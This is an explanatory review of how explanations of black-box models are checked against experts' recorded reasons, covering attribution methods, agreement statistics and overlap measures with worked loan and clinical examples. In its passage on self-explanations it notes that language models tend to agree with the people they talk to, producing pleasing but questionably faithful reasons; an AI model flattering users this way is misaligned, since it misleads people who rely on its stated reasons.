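# Agreement between explanations of black-box models and human judgement in consequential decisions

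## What is compared when an explanation is checked against human judgement?

Banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help make consequential decisions, which seriously affect a person's health, liberty, money or family. Many of these are black-box models, meaning that people cannot follow how the model gets from input to output because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. A separate method can supply a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for an output after the model has produced it. One common way to check such an explanation is to compare it with the human reference, the recorded reasons that people, usually experts, give for the same case. Agreement, which many papers call alignment, is how closely the explanation matches the human reference under a stated measure.

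Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its model puts the applicant's risk of default at 60%. An explanation method attributes the score to high debt and low income. A credit officer reads the file and says she would have refused for the same two reasons, so her judgement and the explanation agree completely. If the model had actually relied on the applicant's postcode, which tends to go with low income and high debt in the bank's records, and the explanation method had attributed the score to those two features instead, the officer would have no way of noticing.

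In the example, the model relied on the postcode, but the explanation reports debt and income, which the officer counts as good reasons. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model relied on, and plausibility is how convincing or reasonable it seems to people. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confused the two properties. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

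The bank and the applicant most want to know whether the model relied on things a competent officer would accept. Nobody can check this directly because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, the model's decision process is not open to observation. Researchers instead compare the officer's judgement with an explanation of the model's decision. Agreement between the two is informative about the model only to the extent that the explanation is faithful, and researchers have to judge even faithfulness by proxies.

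The literature uses "plausibility" and "agreement" loosely. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, define plausibility as agreement with human annotations, treating the two as synonyms. They can differ, though, since a reader may be convinced by an explanation that names none of the passages an expert marked. The human reference may also be inaccurate. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites findings from cognitive science that people may lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that they can give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly switched. The officer's stated reasons may therefore be sound without being the ones that led to her decision.

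### What each kind of explanation outputs

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the black box in the neighbourhood of one case. The best-known method is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It first breaks the case into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It then switches parts off at random, thousands of times if need be, and records what the black box outputs for each altered version. Finally it fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original and allowing only a handful of parts a non-zero weight. In symbols, the explanation of a case $x$ is

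$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $g$ a candidate simple model, $\mathcal{L}$ the error of $g$ in imitating $f$ (weighted by closeness to $x$, which is $\pi_x$), and $\Omega$ a penalty for complexity. The output is a short list of weighted parts. For a patient whom a model labels as having flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the label and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The list holds only near that patient. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, liken such approximations to Newtonian physics, which serves engineers well within its range and misleads anyone who does not know where the range ends.

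LIME's list is an attribution, a score for each input feature saying how much it contributed to the output. Shapley values are attributions too, with a stricter rule for dividing the credit. The rule comes from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to single predictions under the name SHAP. Start with no feature known, reveal the features one at a time, and note how much the model's expected output moves at each step. The size of a step depends on the order, so average over all orders. For feature $i$ in the full set $F$,

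$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds on top of $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

With two features, the sum is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the model predicts a default risk of 10% with neither low income nor high debt, 20% with low income alone, 30% with high debt alone, and 60% with both.

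| Order | Low income adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 20 − 10 = 10 points | 60 − 20 = 40 points |
| Debt first | 60 − 30 = 30 points | 30 − 10 = 20 points |
| Average | 20 points | 30 points |

Income gets 20 points and debt gets 30, which add up to the 50-point difference between the starting risk and the applicant's risk. Alone, the income problem would have added only 10 points and the debt problem 20. The other 20 points arise only when both problems are present, and the Shapley rule splits them evenly.

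Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with three properties: the scores sum to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger. It is unique only once "absent" has been defined. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard for feature attribution and compares eight versions that differ in this definition. An absent feature may take a fixed reference value, a random value from the data, or a value typical of similar cases. Each version can rank the same applicant's features differently.

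The even split can also produce an odd list of reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine an applicant with four risk factors. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, which is more than correcting either of the listed ones would.

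For images, the usual attribution is a saliency map, a heat map over the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes each pixel's heat as the magnitude of the derivative of the network's score for a class with respect to that pixel. A small change to a hot pixel would alter the score a lot. The computation takes a single backward pass through the network and needs no human marking, and the resulting map can be compared directly with an outline that a radiologist has drawn.

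In text, a rationale is the set of passages that a person or a method marks as the grounds for a decision. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained one component to pick words from the input together with another that predicts from those words alone. The training penalises wrong predictions, long selections and scattered ones, and uses no human-marked passages. On beer reviews, 96% of the words picked for the appearance rating fell within sentences that people had labelled as being about appearance, against 81% for a model with an attention mechanism (learned weights on the words) and 38% for a simpler classifier. The selection is part of the model, so it is more a restriction on what the predictor sees than a post-hoc explanation.

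A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but several may hold at once, and Wachter and colleagues think a varied set is often more useful than the single nearest one. Suppose the bank in the two-feature model refuses anyone whose risk is above 25%. Without the high debt, the applicant's risk falls from 60% to 20% and she gets the loan. Without the low income, it falls only to 30% and she does not. The smallest sufficient change is therefore to the debt alone, while the Shapley values attribute two fifths of the added risk to income. Both explanations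 are true of the same model, but an officer whose reasons were "debt and income" would match the Shapley values fully and the counterfactual by half. The measured agreement therefore depends partly on which question the explanation answers.

Influential training cases answer yet another question, namely which past examples made the model give this output. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how the prediction would change if a given training case had been missing. Retraining without each case in turn would be far too slow, so they estimate the effect of giving case $z$ slightly more weight on the model's error at the case in question:

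$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The two gradients $\nabla L$ measure how each case's error responds to the model's parameters, and $H^{-1}$ accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrain those parameters. With $n$ training cases, multiplying by $-1/n$ approximates the effect of removing one. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates for the 500 most influential cases closely matched the results when Koh and Liang removed each one and retrained the model. The output is a ranked list of cases, which for the refused applicant would be earlier borrowers. An officer could compare them with the files she would have thought of.

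Self-explanations are the reasons a language model writes for its own answer, either afterwards or as step-by-step working beforehand. They are the easiest explanations to compare with human reasons because they come in the same form. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call them highly plausible and questionably faithful. Training rewards coherent and helpful text, and language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to. Both make the reasons pleasing to read. Their faithfulness is in doubt because the model writes them by the same process that produced the answer, with no separate record of that process to consult, and because a request for reasons can itself change the answer.

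### Why the match matters

Someone who has to act on a model's advice needs a way to reject it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that in fraud detection, credit and healthcare, people usually review the model's score before a final decision is made, often under time pressure. A clinician can use an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, but Shanklin and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation could lead the clinician to rely on the wrong grounds.

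An explanation should also serve the person affected by the decision. Wachter and colleagues say it should help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show what she could change to get a different result. Lenders in the United States must by law state their principal reasons for refusing credit. A reason that no one would recognise as grounds for refusal serves none of these aims, and a sensible-sounding reason that the model never used leads her to change the wrong thing.

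Accuracy alone does not show whether a model's reasons are sound, because a model can score well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the data but is not a sound reason for the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Any reader of the explanation could see that these words are not a valid way to tell the two groups apart, which the accuracy figure did not reveal.

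Dembinsky and colleagues produced the same failure on purpose. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a cue that went with the correct label, such as a coloured square in the corner. Models trained with a more reliable cue did better on test images where the cue still went with the label, and worse on images where it was assigned at random.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

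All of this assumes that someone has already chosen a black-box model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should usually choose an interpretable model instead.

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation worth having alongside the black box must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matches the model's outputs 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones. Even a perfect match in outputs would not show that the explanation uses the same features as the model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and accused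 COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Other explanations give too little information. Her saliency maps for a photograph of a husky look essentially the same whether they are presented as evidence for "Siberian husky" or for "transverse flute".

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must predict less accurately, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. The rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box for predicting default and then explain it.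 Readable models performed just as well on the data, and one that Rudin helped create won a prize. She suggests this is because many different models usually fit a finite dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough collection of them is likely to include a simple one. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

Where such a model exists, the comparison with human judgement is much easier. A judge can read the three rules, see that the first depends on sex, and object, without relying on a separate explanation that might misstate the rule. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. Researchers had treated attention mechanisms in language-processing models as interpretable by design until later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the models'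 reasoning.

The practical reply to Rudin is that opaque systems are in use anyway. Ribeiro and colleagues had already used this to justify a method that works on any model, since many of the best classifiers of the time were not readable. Rudin attributes much of the continued use of opaque models to the money companies earn from keeping them secret and to the expertise and hard computation needed to build readable ones. She saw policy as the only way around the commercial obstacle. Eight years later, Shanklin and colleagues describe lenders moving beyond simple scorecards to more complex machine-learning models. Rudin's evidence is also strongest for tabular data. She could cite readable networks for photographs that were approximately as accurate as the black boxes they came from, but the language models that hospitals are now exploring for clinical decision support are a much harder case.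 Rudin also accepts that a post-hoc explanation can expose a gross error. She writes that explaining the black box would have been enough to reveal that a network for reading chest X-rays was using the word "portable" printed on the image, which described the equipment rather than the patient's lungs.

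## How is expert reasoning recorded so that an explanation can be compared with it?

To compare an explanation with an expert's reasoning, the expert must first record that reasoning in a form that matches the explanation. A saliency map can be compared with an outline drawn on the same image, and a list of Shapley values with a list of features and weights. The six common forms of human reference differ in what the expert sees, whether she already knows the outcome (such as the court's ruling or the confirmed diagnosis), and how much of her reasoning they leave out.

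| Form of reference | What the expert sees | Does she know the outcome? | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked passages | The text of the case | In some studies | How the passages support the conclusion |
| Outlined image regions | The image, often with the name of the finding | Often | What it was about the region that mattered |
| Ranked or weighted features | One case file, or a series of invented cases | Usually not | How the features combined in a particular case |
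| Decision rules | A labelled example, or no case at all | Yes, if there is an example | Why the rule works |
| Lists of criteria | No particular case | No | Which criterion should decide a given case |
| Ratings of finished explanations | A case and an explanation of it | The explanation usually points to one | The expert's own reasons |

When annotators record their reasoning by marking passages, what they mark depends a lot on their instructions. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) compares two collections of texts that annotators had marked for sentiment. In one, a set of film reviews, they marked the most important words for telling someone to see the film or avoid it. In the other, they marked every word that reflected the sentiment. An explanation that named three decisive words could agree well with the markings in the first collection and badly with those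 in the second. For some conclusions, annotators have nothing to mark, since no passage in a polite comment proves that it contains no personal attack.

It also matters whether the expert knows how the case ended. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) told a lawyer that the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation and asked for the facts that supported it. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) withheld the ruling and asked their experts to predict it. They worried that experts who knew the ruling and disagreed with it would give distorted reasons for it. Neither procedure records how the expert reasoned from the facts to the conclusion. Two lawyers might mark the same sentence about a delayed trial, one because the delay was long and the other because the state gave no excuse for it, and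 the record would show perfect agreement. Similarly, an outline on a chest X-ray shows where the radiologist looked, but not whether the radiologist's judgement rested on the density, edge or position of the shadow.

Researchers can obtain feature weights without asking experts for their reasons. In judgement analysis, clinicians decide a series of invented cases, and the researcher works out from their decisions how much each item of information counted. *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations* reports average weights for three grades of hospital doctor, scaled to add up to 100. Consultants gave the chest X-ray 26 points and heart rate 22. Middle-grade doctors gave the X-ray only 6 and relied most on lung signs (24) and a history of heart disease (22), while junior doctors gave the X-ray 43. The weights also differed considerably among doctors of the same grade.

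A rule is more informative than a weight because another person can apply it. Tan gives the example of a rule that finds married couples in news text by looking for the words "and his wife" between two names, which works but conveys nothing about marriage. Written accounts of how the evidence leads to the conclusion are closer to what people ordinarily mean by an explanation, but they are hard to collect. For example, one annotator was asked why a sentence about men apparently attending a gay pride festival implies that men are attending a festival, and just restated the conclusion that the men are attending the festival.

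Experts can also list in advance what good reasoning in their field should contain. The T-FIX benchmark scores language models' written explanations against such lists. An older list, IDEA, is used to grade the notes medical students write when a patient is admitted to hospital. It gives up to four points for the summary of the case and up to two each for the range of possible diagnoses, the support for the leading one, and the discussion of the alternatives. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) applied IDEA to the output of a language model they had trained to predict death or sepsis in intensive care. Their proposed method, also called TRIAGE, has the model write out the evidence for each possible outcome before it gives a risk.

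Rating a finished explanation requires the least from the expert, who reads and scores it without having to say what her own reasons would have been. A fluent text may also suggest reasons to her. Jang and colleagues had two clinicians rate explanations from several systems on a scale of 1 to 5. The general-purpose model GPT-5.1 had the highest average, 4.68, ahead of TRIAGE at 4.48, although it was clearly worse at identifying the patients who would die (49 against 59 on a 100-point measure). Ratings like these measure plausibility, so Jang and colleagues had to test faithfulness separately, by erasing the measurements that TRIAGE's explanations cited. TRIAGE's predictions changed far more than when the same number of measurements were erased at random.

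### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Two experts who marked words at random would still agree about many of them, mostly by leaving the same words unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items on which the two experts agree and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

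Suppose two lawyers each mark 20 words in a passage of 100.

| | Lawyer B marks | Lawyer B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A marks | 8 | 12 |
| Lawyer A leaves | 12 | 68 |

They agree on 76 of the 100 words, 8 that both marked and 68 that both left unmarked, so $P_o$ = 0.76. Most of this agreement would be expected by chance. If each had marked 20 words at random, both would have marked a given word with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both would have left it unmarked with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so $P_e$ = 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25.

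This calculation uses each lawyer's own rate of marking as the baseline, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* describes. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* includes another baseline, in which each observer tosses a fair coin, so $P_e$ is 0.5 and the same marks would give a coefficient of 0.52. Chance-corrected figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies define chance in the same way. Several studies below use Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient related to kappa that allows for more than two annotators and for ordered scales.

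For scores on a scale, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things being scored:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation due to some raters being more generous than others. The ICC that includes this term measures absolute agreement. A second version omits it and measures consistency, which is whether the scores rise and fall together. If one clinician gives three explanations 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.33. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a gap between them reveals a systematic difference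 between raters. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

### How far experts agree with one another

Xu and colleagues gave two specialists in human rights law the facts of 40 European cases, averaging about 2,800 words, and the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that each applicant said the state had breached. Applicants cited 1.9 articles on average, which made 76 pairs of case and article. For each pair, the specialists predicted the ruling and marked the words that supported their prediction. Their agreement on which words to mark, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, averaged 0.24. It ranged from −0.03 to 0.56, and only 13 pairs scored above 0.4.

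Much of the disagreement seems to have arisen because the question was underspecified. The specialists knew which articles were at issue but not which complaint was the main one or which part of an article it concerned. Mean kappa was 0.09 for complaints missing from the Court's own database entries, which tend to be the secondary ones, and 0.28 for the rest. It was 0.15 for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which has many sub-parts, and 0.26 for the other articles. Agreement was also lower when the statement of facts had more paragraphs. Carelessness is an unlikely cause, since both specialists had helped to refine the guidelines on ten practice cases.

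Xu and colleagues report that the specialists' marks were more alike when they predicted different rulings (0.34) than when they predicted the same one (0.23). They suggest that the two specialists picked out the same facts but interpreted them differently. However, they also say that they coded the variable as 1 when the predictions were the same, which would reverse the finding.

In Jang and colleagues' study, two clinicians each rated 120 explanations, four for each of 30 stays in intensive care. Their absolute-agreement ICC was 0.61 for helpfulness, 0.35 for consistency and 0.11 for correctness. They agreed least about correctness, although it sounds like the most factual of the three. This is partly because one clinician gave 87.5% of the explanations full marks for correctness, and the ICC tends to be low when scores vary little. Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to such bunching,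 was 0.59. One clinician also gave higher scores overall, averaging 4.51 against the other's 3.72. The four systems kept the same order on every criterion after Jang and colleagues adjusted for this, but GPT-5.1's lead over TRIAGE came from only one clinician's ratings.

Psychiatrists agreed less with one another in a study of chatbot safety. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The replies were advice rather than explanations of a model's decision, but scoring a finished text is the same task. After the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes aligning their standards, their intraclass correlations (ICCs) on eight criteria ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. They disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention deficit disorder,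 where the stakes are lower.

The lowest figure was for whether a reply made a chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 on this criterion, including 96% of the replies that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that she gave high marks only to replies that reminded the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them, whereas her colleague was satisfied if a reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are defensible, and more training in using the scale would not have resolved the disagreement.

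Annotators also disagree about hate speech. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of English posts on which three annotators reached an alpha of only 0.42 for the label and 0.49 for the words that justified it. For Brazilian comments about politicians, which two experts labelled as offensive or inoffensive, the figures were 0.75 and 0.62. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) reports agreement of 0.84 for marks on film reviews, 0.64 on ungrammatical sentences and 0.46 on hateful posts. For the first two tasks, it uses marks made by a language model for training and human marks for testing, so it is worth checking who made a set of marks before treating it as a record of human judgement.

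The usual way to merge several annotators' marks is to keep the words that most of them chose. Muscato and colleagues object that this erases disagreement. If three people each mark a different word as the offensive one, no word is kept. They prefer to give each word a weight that reflects how many people marked it.

### What counts as a good score

Agreement between experts is the standard for judging an explanation's score. Xu and colleagues also compared their specialists' marks with attributions from six models that predict the Court's rulings. Kappa was about 0.12 with one specialist and 0.09 to 0.10 with the other. These scores are close to total failure against a perfect 1, but they are between two fifths and half of the 0.24 that a second specialist achieved, which is still poor. The models that predicted rulings more accurately matched the specialists no better. An explanation that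 scored 0.6 against one specialist would most likely reflect her personal habits, such as marking long passages, as well as her legal judgement.

The standard is not a strict ceiling, because an explanation can match the average of several experts better than the experts match one another. Averaging cancels out individual quirks. If a single rater's ICC is $r$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

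$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists had a pooled ICC of 0.27, which rises to 0.53 when their ratings are averaged. But the formula treats disagreement as noise. If one psychiatrist gives a 2 on principle and another gives a 4 on principle, an explanation that matched their average of 3 would match neither one's clinical judgement. And if a study has only one expert, which Xu and colleagues say was the norm in earlier legal work, nobody can calculate the standard.

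### Do the marked passages contain enough to decide the case?

The words people mark as reasons for a label can be incomplete even when the annotators agree. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tested this on six collections of everyday text, including film reviews, fact-checking and personal attacks on Wikipedia. It gave models only the marked words and, separately, the text with those words removed. If the marked words contain the grounds for the label, a model should make the same prediction from them as from the full text, and be less confident without them.

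The human marks often failed. In one fact-checking example, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the sentence with the release date, which referred to the album only as "it", but not the sentence with its title, and the model's confidence fell sharply. In another example, the annotator marked one insult but missed a second, so removing the marked insult had almost no effect. Some failures came from the model, which in one case failed to detect from "sits" and "laying" that two sentences contradicted each other.

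In five of the six collections, RoBERTa, the most accurate model Carton and colleagues tried, depended more than simple classifiers did on text that annotators had not marked. But in four of the six, it predicted the label more accurately from the marked words alone than from the full text, in some cases only after training on marked words. The marked words worked well for fact-checking, reading comprehension and long film reviews, and badly for short review snippets and personal attacks. Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers should not simply treat human rationales as a gold standard. When an attribution includes words that no annotator marked, the model may be relying on a shortcut, or the annotators may have left out something that the decision needs.

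### Do people know their own reasons?

Psychologists raise the more basic objection that people may not know why they decided as they did. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), which *Stranger than Fiction* recounts, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Position strongly affected their choices, and they chose the rightmost pair most often, but they did not mention position when they explained their choices.

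In the first experiment on choice blindness, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then asked them to explain their choice. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to present the rejected face as the chosen one. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants reported the swap in only 13% of these trials, and mostly gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The same paper offers evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people detect some swaps without saying so, which makes the effect less extreme than it first appeared. Tan cites a similar problem in research on admissions decisions, where people used legitimate information to justify preferences that rested on race.

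More recent evidence gives introspection more support. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then to say how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. Many people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high without them (0.75 and 0.82). People also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices. They were much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes.

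The participants were members of the public who were given a list of the attributes. A credit officer with an application form is in a similar position, so her account of which items she weighed may be fairly good. A radiologist who sees at a glance that something is wrong has no such list to draw on when reporting her reasons.

An expert's stated reasons can be a useful reference even if they don't describe what caused the decision, because they can still describe what would justify it. A bank that wants to know whether its model refuses loans on sound grounds needs to know which grounds are sound, and a loan officer can identify them even if a bad mood influenced her own decision. Likewise, if an admissions officer favours a candidate because of race but cites the candidate's grades, the grades are still a legitimate reason, and a model that relied on them would be doing better than the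 officer. However, when the reference is used this way, a match between it and the model's explanation doesn't support the claim that the model reasons as experts do.

People can also be biased in which reasons they choose after making a decision. The admissions officer might cite grades for one candidate and sporting achievements for the next, depending on whom she wanted to admit. This is harder to do if she writes down her criteria before she sees any candidates.

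Experts can also be wrong about what justifies a decision. Tan distinguishes tasks in which a model imitates human judgement from tasks in which the right answer comes from events in the world, such as the effect of a medical treatment. Predicting loan default or death in hospital is a task of the second kind, where experts may miss patterns that a model finds. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* compared the weights nurses gave to patients' vital signs with the weights that best predicted risk. On written cases, the nurses gave too little weight to consciousness, breathing rate and systolic blood pressure, and too much to heart rate and temperature, so an explanation that matched their judgement perfectly would have reproduced these mistakes.

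## How is agreement measured?

A loan file has ten fields, and a credit officer marks fields 1 to 4 as her reasons for refusing the loan. An explanation method gives each field an attribution for the model's refusal, and the attributions add up to 1.

| Field | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's mark | yes | yes | yes | yes | | | | | | |
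| Attribution | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The agreement between these two rows ranges from 0.14 to 1, depending on the measure. Researchers have many measures to choose from and no accepted standard. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups, which cover much more than agreement with people. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that a third of them used no measure and offered only examples that looked reasonable.

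### Overlap after a cut-off

The officer's marks are all-or-nothing and the attributions are graded, so evaluators often keep the highest attributions and discard the rest. Keeping three leaves fields 1, 2 and 7. If $S$ is the set of kept fields and $G$ the set the officer marked, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S|}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|}\qquad\text{IoU}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S\cup G|}$$

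Precision is the share of the explanation's fields that the officer also marked, here 2/3. It is low when the explanation contains reasons she did not give. Recall is the share of her fields that the explanation includes, here 2/4. It is low when the explanation leaves out reasons she gave. Intersection over union (IoU), or overlap for short, is the number of fields the two sets share divided by the number of distinct fields they contain together, here 2/5, or 0.40. Both extra and missing reasons lower it.

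F1 also combines the two faults. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

In the loan file, F1 is 0.57. The second form of the equation shows that F1 and overlap always rank explanations of a single case in the same order. F1 is higher than overlap except at 0 and 1, where they are equal.

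All four figures depend on how many fields the evaluator keeps.

| Fields kept | Precision | Recall | Overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

An explanation that names every field in the file gets the same overlap and F1 as one that names only the top three, so the bank could not use either score to tell the two apart.

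In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) report overlap, precision (which they call "saliency coverage") and recall ("ground truth coverage"). They use these three scores, together with whether the model was right, to sort cases into eight patterns, which they illustrate with photographs.

| Scores | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap | Human aligned: a trailer truck, recognised from nearly the whole truck | Confuser: a moped, classified as a motor scooter |
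| High precision, low recall | Sufficient subset: a tractor, recognised from its tyre | Insufficient subset: a shopping cart holding two dogs, classified as a whippet from their faces |
| High recall, low precision | Context dependent: a streetcar, recognised from the car and its tracks | Context confusion: a trailer truck beside a field, classified as a harvester |
| Low overlap | Sufficient context: a snowmobile, recognised from a helmet | Distractor: a moped, classified as a church because of the building behind it |

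A dermatologist used the patterns to examine a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. In many of the low-overlap cases, the model had relied on surrounding skin or on artefacts that appeared only in the benign images. After seeing how many there were, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." But the dermatologist was interested rather than alarmed when the model had used the lesion and some skin around it, because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge. Low precision may therefore mean that the outline of the lesion was too tight. In another session, a machine-learning researcher looked through low-overlap beer reviews and found that the human marks on some were incomplete or incorrect, which the researcher had never noticed before.

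The cut-off can also hide a bad reason. For one kind of saliency map, Boggust and colleagues keep only values more than one standard deviation above the mean. In the loan file, this rule puts the cut-off just above 0.20 and drops field 7, the one prominent reason the officer did not give, so precision rises to 1.

### Matching passages in a text

Overlap is harder to define for text, because people mark phrases and sentences rather than separate fields. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven collections of texts with human rationales in *ERASER* and proposed three measures of agreement. They considered exact matching too strict, since one extra word prevents a match but usually leaves the meaning intact. Their first measure therefore divides the number of words two passages share by the number of words in either, counts a selected passage as a match if this overlap with some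 marked passage is above 0.5, and computes F1 from the matches. If an annotator marked ten words and the method selected six of them, the overlap is 6/10, or 0.6, and the passage matches. If the method selected the same six plus three unmarked words, the overlap is 6/13, or 0.46, and the passage does not match.

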